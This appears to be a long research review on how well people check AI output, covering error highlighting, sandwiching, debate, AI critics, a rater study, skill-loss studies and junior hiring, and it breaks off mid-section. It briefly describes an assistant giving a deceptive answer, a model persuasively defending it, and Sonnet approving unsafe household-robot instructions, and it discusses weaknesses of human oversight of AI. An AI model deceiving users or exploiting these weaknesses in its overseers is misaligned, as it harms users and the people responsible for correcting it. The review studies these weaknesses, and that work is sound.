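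Highlighting errors can make reviewers less careful with the rest of the text. If a tool marks a share h of errors, and reviewers catch a share p₁ of marked errors and p₂ of unmarked ones, the overall catch rate is h·p₁ + (1 − h)·p₂. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors without highlighting, but with it catch 80% of marked errors and only 20% of unmarked ones. A tool that marks 60% of errors would raise the catch rate to 56%, but one that marks 30% would lower it to 38%.

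Errors that a tool leaves unmarked may also be especially convincing. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a way to estimate a model's uncertainty about each part of its answer, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. Methods that look for inconsistency give their lowest uncertainty scores to false claims that a model repeats every time. A reviewer who relied on such highlighting would more easily find errors that vary between answers but might overlook those the model repeats consistently.

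### Who benefits, and whether it lasts

Buçinca and colleagues checked whether forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved about equally at picking the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, those who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11%, while the change from 3% to 6% among the rest could easily have been chance. Forcing may therefore help more people notice a problem than fix it.

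None of these trials shows that a procedure brings novices up to the level of experts. In the heart-sound trial, neither professional experience nor self-rated skill changed the results, but the trial had only 11 experienced doctors and could easily have missed a difference. Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing people to think on a task that needs no professional training. For harder work, people with the relevant knowledge should gain most from being made to think, and people without it from accurate highlighting. A direct test would give both remedies to novices and experts facing the same errors.

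It is also unclear whether any benefit would last. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and even the chatbot study showed people warnings for only a week. In the meal experiment, people were worse at resisting bad advice when they used the systems they liked and trusted more, so users or employers might remove the most effective safeguards. Workers who must enter an opinion before seeing the AI's could also start typing anything to get past the screen.

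The Accenture staff apparently did not learn to find errors on their own. Those who had seen highlighting were no more likely than the others to say they now knew what kinds of error to look for. Chakraborty reads this as overconfidence in all three groups. But it may also mean that staff relied on the highlighting to find errors, in which case they would catch fewer again without it.

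## Experiments that give human judges AI help

Asking reviewers to think first does little for those who lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Researchers in scalable oversight hope that AI can supply that knowledge. Someone with no legal training might miss a flaw in a legal argument but see it after a model explains the terms, splits the question into simpler parts or puts the opposing case. If this worked well, the number of experts would no longer limit how much AI output people could check. But the help usually comes from the model whose answer is in doubt, or from a similar one.

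### Sandwiching and its first result

Sandwiching tests this hope on existing models. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, which gives the method its name. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts only supply the correct answers for scoring. This imitates a future in which models know more than the people checking them, except that here experts can still tell whether the answers are right.

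*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early experiment in which participants chatted with a language model while answering questions from two existing tests. MMLU covers factual knowledge, and QuALITY asks about stories too long to finish in the five minutes participants had. People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, and they reported cross-examining it and asking it for specific information.

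In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation. On the factual questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model, but not on the story questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

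The transcripts cannot settle this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions, so long conversations would be correlated with wrong answers even if talking helped. But the simpler strategy is enough to produce the original result. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55% alone, while the model scores 60%. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't, copying its answers on the unknown ones gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%. Together they score higher than either does alone, even though the person has not evaluated any of the model's arguments.

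If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right at a rate m, this strategy scores k + (1 − k)m, which is k(1 − m) better than the model alone. The advantage is 16 points in the example. It falls to two points if the model is right 95% of the time, and to zero if the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers.

The catch rate is also limited because the person corrects the model only on questions they could already answer. As models improve, their remaining errors will tend to be on harder questions that fewer people can answer, so the strategy stops working where people most need help with checking.

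### Sixteen hours of research per person

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 online workers answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than workers who only chatted with it, who were right 69% of the time. Workers who also saw an argument from the model for each option were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

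The main experiment gave people much more time and access to outside evidence. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial opinion and saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final opinion. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

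GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants' final answers were 73% correct with GPT-4's research questions and 74% correct without them. Each person did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes per question, and was no more accurate than someone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have been.

The research questions that GPT-4 suggested were often poor. Recchia and colleagues showed subject experts the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and the experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had labelled high priority, the share was 55%. People with these suggestions moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers just as much as people without them, but moved less towards its right answers. The suggestions seem to have made people doubt right answers without helping them spot wrong ones.

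In both groups, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But some increase would be reasonable. Suppose a person is 75% confident in an answer, and 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer one time in five and never casts doubt on a right one. If they find nothing against the answer, their confidence should rise to 79%. Some participants went much further. One found nothing disputing a wrong answer about surgery and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

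The experiment gives no sign that a few participants were exceptionally good at this. Their scores had a standard deviation of only four to six points, about what chance would produce. If one person in ten had caught nearly all of GPT-4's errors and scored 95%, that alone would have produced a standard deviation of about seven points. Medical, legal or language experience made no significant difference either, but this is weak evidence because the analysis looked only for an effect on overall scores, and a nurse's training would help with only one of the four subjects.

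These were simple forms of help from a 2023 model, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about more elaborate methods.

### Debate and AI critics

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The judge does not need to know the subject if exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. The opposing model has an incentive to look for the flaw and can explain it in terms the judge understands. In the smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, each side made only one argument and could not respond to the other, so the experiment tested a weak version of debate.

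Human judges have done better with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. But in those experiments, the consultant argued for the correct answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it chose itself, which is called open consultancy. If that model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be too. A judge who scored 70% after watching debates would therefore score 20 points higher than one who always believed the consultant in the experiments, but five points lower than one who always believed the open consultant. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any scalable-oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

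Open consultancy is the right comparison for ordinary mistakes by a model with a known record. It is less suitable for a model that might deceive people on the few occasions that matter, because the model's usual accuracy is then a poor guide. An experiment in which half the arguments are for the wrong answer tests whether judges can tell a true case from a false one, as they would need to with a deceptive model.

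In their review of this research, Shi and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Debate might therefore help a manager who must rule on a long contract that two models have read and can quote. There is less reason to expect it to help when the judge has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning.

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work and describes them to the reviewer. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested one on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). According to Shi and colleagues, the critic improved individual reviewers' performance, but reviewers working with it did no better than the critic alone. Such a critic would still be useful to a company that wants its reviewers to find more bugs, but the result would be less reassuring to anyone who relies on the reviewer to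 catch what the critic misses.

### Fewer corrections with AI help

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in July and August 2026. They collected 3,957 questions from eight sets, most of them resembling work that AI overseers do. Raters judged, for example, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether an agent had secretly done something harmful during a long task. The 416 raters were online workers who had experience with AI tasks but were not experts in the subjects. Three raters answered each question under each of three conditions, for a total of 35,613 judgements. Shi and colleagues counted the most common of the three answers as the human answer.

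In one condition, raters had no AI help. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from just taking its top answer. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares each kind of help with no help. The questions are sorted using separate answers that the same model gave on its own. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

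| Human accuracy | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| **Smaller questions from Gemini** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Questions Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |

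Raters' overall accuracy was nearly the same with Sonnet's candidate answers as without them, but they did much worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Of about 1,370 such questions, raters answered roughly 500 correctly without help and roughly 280 with the candidate answers.

People often picked Sonnet's top candidate even when they weren't told which one it was. When that candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in the deception questions, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Choosing at random from the three candidates would have been right a third of the time. Sonnet apparently gave more persuasive reasons for its top candidate than for the others.

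One conversation in the study shows how this happened. A user asked which of several statements about eating disorders applied to their demographic group, and the assistant chose the one saying they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three raters without help recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included the correct reading, but also an argument that the assistant had truthfully said it did not know. Two of the three raters who saw these candidates accepted that argument.

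On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, though its method should have left people more to do. In 86.5% of sessions, the rater had no blanks to complete and could only review Gemini's answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), whose methods Shi and colleagues adapted, also found that dividing up the task failed completely for detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

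The comparison between conditions is observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so different kinds of people may have taken part. Only 11 raters judged the household-robot questions without help, compared with 43 who had help from Gemini. Still, the unassisted raters did better where the model was wrong and worse where it was right, as one would expect if the help pulled people towards the model's answers. If the unassisted raters had simply been more able, they should have done better in both cases.

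The help was also worse than it might have been because neither assistant could search the web, although the models could when Shi and colleagues measured their accuracy on factual and cultural questions. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered human accuracy by 26 points. This probably explains little of the fall in corrections, because that set contained only about 4% of Sonnet's errors on the questions held back for testing.

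### The errors that only people corrected

Unassisted people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Adding people offered more than adding a second model. On the held-out test questions, always choosing correctly between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for always choosing correctly between either model and people.

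A judge who is less accurate than a model can still be useful by making different mistakes. On seven of the eight sets, these non-experts corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

The 12.7% is nevertheless an upper limit on what people could add. About half the questions had two possible answers, so some of the human successes were lucky guesses that nobody could have identified in advance. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that were hard for models, rejecting those on which a model scored above 70% in a trial run, so people had more errors to correct than they would on tasks where models are nearly always right.

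To use these human corrections, an organisation would need a router, a rule that decides whether to accept the person's answer or the model's. The router gains a point each time it picks the person on a question that only people got right, and loses one each time it picks the person on a question that only the model got right. Always picking people would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human or AI answers. The best rule for each combination still scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. The most successful rules for Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy on the test questions from 67% to 68%.

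The routers failed mainly because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Human confidence, measured by how much the three raters agreed, was higher for the right answer 64% of the time.

Confidence was least useful when a model made the same mistake every time. In many of the household-robot questions, Sonnet approved an unsafe instruction in all five attempts, while all three people refused it. The router treated this as a tie and chose the AI's answer, losing 39 human corrections. One rule for Gemini accepted the human answer on 54 of 3,163 questions and recovered 15 of 418 possible corrections. Three of the routers, including two that used the question text instead of confidence, each missed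 about 59% of human corrections in the robot, deception and sabotage questions, but 3% to 4% in the others.

An organisation that cares more about preventing unsafe actions than about avoiding delay could send every such tie to a person. This would recover some of those corrections but also cause more false rejections. It works only if people form their opinions independently, and the AI help in this study made their errors more like the model's.

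### Researchers looking for errors in published studies

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people who knew the subject to three conditions. At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science article, find errors in its code or data, and suggest further tests of its conclusions. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and others had to do everything through ChatGPT and promised not to read the article, data or code themselves.

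| Average per team | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

After adjustment for differences between teams, teams with ChatGPT found about one fewer major error than teams without AI (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7). Major errors were ones that could affect the article's claims, such as combining two datasets incorrectly. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT may have drawn attention to small problems in the code and away from whether the analysis made sense.

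Another measure gives weaker support. Teams with ChatGPT missed a larger share of the errors that the organisers already knew about in some articles, but the difference was only four percentage points, with an interval from five points smaller to 14 larger. ChatGPT has also improved greatly since 2024. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that AI help is harmless to experts, who can follow wrong advice that they could have rejected.

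The number of major errors found by teams without AI varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.6, twice the 1.3 that chance would produce if every team had the same expected count. Some of this variation probably reflects skill, but the articles also differed, and teams using the statistical program Stata found more major errors than those using R. Among the teams with ChatGPT, those with more AI experience seemed to find errors faster, but the groups were too small to be sure.

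### When the experts disagree

Sandwiching assumes that experts can say which answers are right, but experts may not agree about some of the most important work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

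Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. But when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, agreement with researchers from the other pair rose to 68%. Researchers were this confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion (18%).

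To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in a stricter check that used only the 50 comparisons for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the choices 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten points, and nearly all the others were close to chance. With so few comparisons, the test cannot reliably rank the models.

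The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and might have agreed more with more time. Their agreement also does not prove they were right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. But the results suggest that expertise alone does not make someone a reliable judge of such proposals. An organisation might do better to ask several experts, let them talk, and act only on the judgements they are sure of, though this would leave most proposals undecided. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because a program can verify them, but no program can yet determine which research is worth doing.

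### Skilled and unskilled judges

No experiment here shows that AI help brings unskilled judges up to the level of skilled ones at catching errors. Most could not have shown it, because they tested only one kind of judge. Shi and colleagues used only non-expert raters, and *TASTE* used only specialists. Brodeur and colleagues included both students and professors but mixed them within teams.

AI help can make novices score as well as experts simply because both copy the model. Similarly, the professionals in Noy and Zhang's trial produced more equal work because they handed in ChatGPT's drafts almost unchanged. But experts who copy the model no longer correct its errors. To show that help improves oversight, an experiment would have to find that novices catch more of the model's errors when they have help, without rejecting many more of its correct answers. In the study by Shi and colleagues,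 participants caught fewer errors with help.

The most promising alternative is to give judges evidence and withhold the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. Non-experts then have something new to reason from and no answer to copy. This should help most with claims that a document can confirm or refute. It would probably help less with a mistake like label leakage, where the reviewer already has the evidence on screen but does not know what it means.

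## Studies of whether AI use erodes the skill of checking

No experiment so far shows that AI help can replace reviewers who know the subject, so oversight still depends on how many of them there are. Most learned by doing the work that models now do. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) applies this point to legal work. An experienced lawyer can see that an AI-written memo has left out a controlling precedent because they once made the same mistake and a colleague corrected it. A junior lawyer who starts out reviewing AI drafts has not had the chance to learn from that mistake.

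AI use could reduce the supply of reviewers because experts who stop practising may lose skill, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators, and beginners may never acquire it. Experts' loss of skill should be noticeable within months, and a refresher course might reverse it. Beginners' failure to learn may go unnoticed until today's experts retire. It is also harder to measure because beginners have no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers need a similar group who learned without AI.

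### Experts working without AI again

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark possible ones on the screen. The researchers compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

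The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so detection could have fallen because the later patients were healthier or because detection varies with the season. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for differences the researchers recorded. Even if AI caused the fall, Sánchez notes, the doctors may have changed their behaviour rather than lost ability. Someone used to on-screen prompts may look less carefully without them, and could perhaps correct that within days.

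A Norwegian trial did not find the same fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
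| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after losing AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before AI (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian trial is evidence against a loss that large, but both results are consistent with a smaller one.

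The two studies also measured different things. Sánchez cites a trial in which AI helped doctors find mainly adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of them 5 mm or less. If doctors stopped looking for the smallest growths on their own, the Norwegian measure would not show the change.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, yet their performance without AI had not reliably improved. Because every doctor in the trial used AI, it is impossible to tell whether AI held back their learning or they would have improved little anyway. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

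Evidence from office work is also mixed. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study of an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for. But Yao also notes that the customer-support workers studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond handled chats faster during outages of their AI tool than they had before getting it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

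### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on acquiring the knowledge needed to check AI work. The researchers gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

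Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding faults in code (debugging), reading code and explaining the concepts behind the library. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, which the paper reports as a 17% difference. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the published effect size, is one to seven marks. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

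The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which were most like checking a model's code. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works.

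Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
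| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, as much as the group without AI. But they chose their own approach and may have been more motivated or more able. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the full groups at random, so such differences cannot explain the gap between those groups, and having AI available did reduce learning on average. The study does not show whether a person who delegates everything would learn more if told to ask questions instead.

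The people who had AI fix or verify their code scored lowest. There were only four of them, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about the common practice of asking an AI whether its own output is right.

The experiment took about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results don't show what people would remember after a month, or whether those who delegated would catch up once their job required them to know Trio. Participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to study. They also used a chat assistant, which is an old kind of tool. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users have even less to do, but they did not test one.

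Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate but raises two objections, one of them about speed. Many participants retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it, and excluding them, the AI users were 25% faster. The retypers learned no more than those who pasted.

Goedecke's other objection is that faster workers do more tasks and may learn more in total. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task, roughly the ratio of the two quiz scores, would need to do a third more tasks to keep up. The AI group's two-minute saving would allow only about 9% more. A faster tool could save enough time for those extra tasks, but delegated tasks may all leave out the same thing, such as practice at finding faults.

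### Giving up sooner

Checking also takes persistence, because a reviewer often has to keep looking when nothing seems wrong. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 online participants. People worked on fractions or reading questions, some with GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

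| Last three problems | Solved, had AI earlier | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

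In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, as in the Trio experiment, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of person who asks for hints.

The comparison group had also just practised on their own, while many AI users had not, so some of the gap may be due to a lack of recent practice rather than lost ability. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and took no later test. The result is a reason to worry about reviewers who check work unaided straight after hours of AI-assisted work, but it is little evidence about the effect of years of AI use.

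### When AI help improves later performance

Other experiments have found that people can learn from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), there were 211 participants, and those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when later tested without it. Most of the gain lasted a week. Students who asked AI for explanations gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a University of Minnesota study in which using AI early in a project did not harm law students' later work without it.

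A school experiment that Fan reviews is more informative about why results differ, because the researchers controlled the kind of help students got. Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics, giving some an ordinary GPT-4 tutor and others a version that offered hints instead of solutions. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary tutor scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The hint version caused no detectable loss. These results support the idea that learning depends on who does the thinking, although the hint version may still have caused a loss that the study didn't detect.

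The effect of AI use on skill may also depend on existing expertise. Autor et al. (2025) registered a trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, to test whether a specialised drafting tool affects how quickly lawyers at different levels gain skill. Yao reports that after three months, when everyone worked without AI, only the senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. If this pattern is general, AI use will produce some excellent junior reviewers and some who cannot check AI's work.

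### Practice records and tests without AI

Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 to look for these two groups in real practice. Yao models skill as a function L(e, a) of the learner's effort e and AI use a. AI makes effort more productive, but L(0, a) = 0, so someone who makes no effort gains no skill however much AI they use. Two people can therefore submit equally good code while only one is learning.

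Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao built an indirect measure from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among the majority of users, who face no supervised test, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a skill-rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. The measure had no clear relationship with rating gains among users who had reached the finals of either of two international contests that ban AI.

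In one of those contests, larger shifts towards AI-style practice were associated with slightly higher scores among people who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived. Yao thinks this is because qualifying rounds without AI eliminate people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to learn.

The evidence for this interpretation is thin. The contest result depends on 67 newer competitors, and each score belongs to a team of three. A larger share of contest finalists (43.3%) than of ordinary users (33.5%) dropped out of the rating analysis, which could have created part of the difference between the groups. The indirect measure may not reflect AI use, because the change in practice did not clearly begin with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT and was largest on fairly hard problems, not the easy ones that AI was most likely to solve. Yao therefore describes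 the findings as associations, not proof of causation.

The study is still a good reason to test people without AI. An employer can't learn much from a trainee's finished work about whether they can review a model's code, because trainees who lack that skill can produce finished work too.

### What usage data leave out

AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but Fan explains why researchers cannot tell from these records whether users are gaining skill. Learning is the change in a person's ability without AI over a period of use, and the records contain only the conversation and some version of the work produced with AI. A student who worked through an essay with AI and one who delegated it may hand in equally good essays, even though they learned different amounts.

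Labelling conversations as "collaboration" or "delegation" does not solve this, because a person can accept hints without thinking about them, or ask for a complete answer and check it line by line.

The records also come mostly from skilled work. Fan matched published data on Claude use with the education that 670 occupations require. Average exposure to AI was 12% to 13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree, and below 1% in those that need little preparation. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap, because the data mostly cover people using a stock of expertise they already have and contain little evidence about how new expertise forms.

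Fan cites one learning platform that had both usage records and supervised tests. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could answer. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were improving.

Fan proposes a study to measure how much students learn when they use general-purpose assistants. It would randomly vary whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback, and link students' conversations, with their consent, to later tests taken without AI. The study would need thousands of participants because effects are probably smaller in ordinary use than in experiments.

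### Fewer junior jobs

Even good training cannot produce reviewers if employers stop hiring beginners. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that employers are already doing this because AI does the routine work that used to train juniors, and that today's productivity gains may not last once the experts behind them leave. It is a commentary rather than an empirical study, and the employment data are less clear than its argument.

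In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that an earlier estimate from this research was about 16%, with no effect on workers in their thirties or older. It also describes a British study in which companies using AI hired fewer junior staff.

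Figures from other countries give less support to the idea that AI is blocking entry to skilled work. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), Rinehart told a US Senate committee that popular debate had gone beyond the evidence.

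A fall in junior hiring would take years to affect the supply of experienced reviewers. The radiologists who best resisted wrong AI suggestions in the mammogram experiment averaged more than 15 years of experience. People who did not get junior jobs in 2023 would have reached that level in about 2038.

The number of future reviewers depends on training as well as hiring. Suppose that 60 of every 100 juniors normally become capable reviewers. If employers hired 19% fewer juniors and only 45% of those hired became capable, the number would fall from 60 to about 36. But if better teaching, perhaps with AI, raised the share to 74%, the number would stay at about 60 despite the reduced hiring.

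### How much of the fear is inference

The best-supported claim is that people who hand a task to AI tend to learn less from it, at least in the short term. The claim that the pool of reviewers is shrinking is mostly inferred from that. This inference assumes that people don't make up the missing learning later, and that what they failed to learn would have helped them catch a model's errors. None of the experiments tested the second assumption directly by training one group with AI and another without it for months, then asking both to find planted errors. The claim that experienced reviewers are losing skill is weaker still, because the two colonoscopy studies disagree.

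Waiting for clearer signs would be risky, because AI-assisted output can look normal while the people producing it learn little. Employers could start measuring now by having each year's trainees check a comparable set of AI-written work with planted errors, without using AI. They would also need to test some current experts before those people retire or change how they work. Otherwise, there would be no record of how well reviewers trained without AI could check such work.

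## Records and interviews from real use

Most experiments on checking AI output lasted no more than a few hours and used tasks that researchers had chosen. AI companies have records of far more people working on their own projects over months. Other researchers have watched people check an agent's work or asked them how they do it. This evidence is usually closer to everyday oversight, but most of it doesn't include a list of the errors in the AI's work.

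### Expertise and success in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares how novices and experts fared in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

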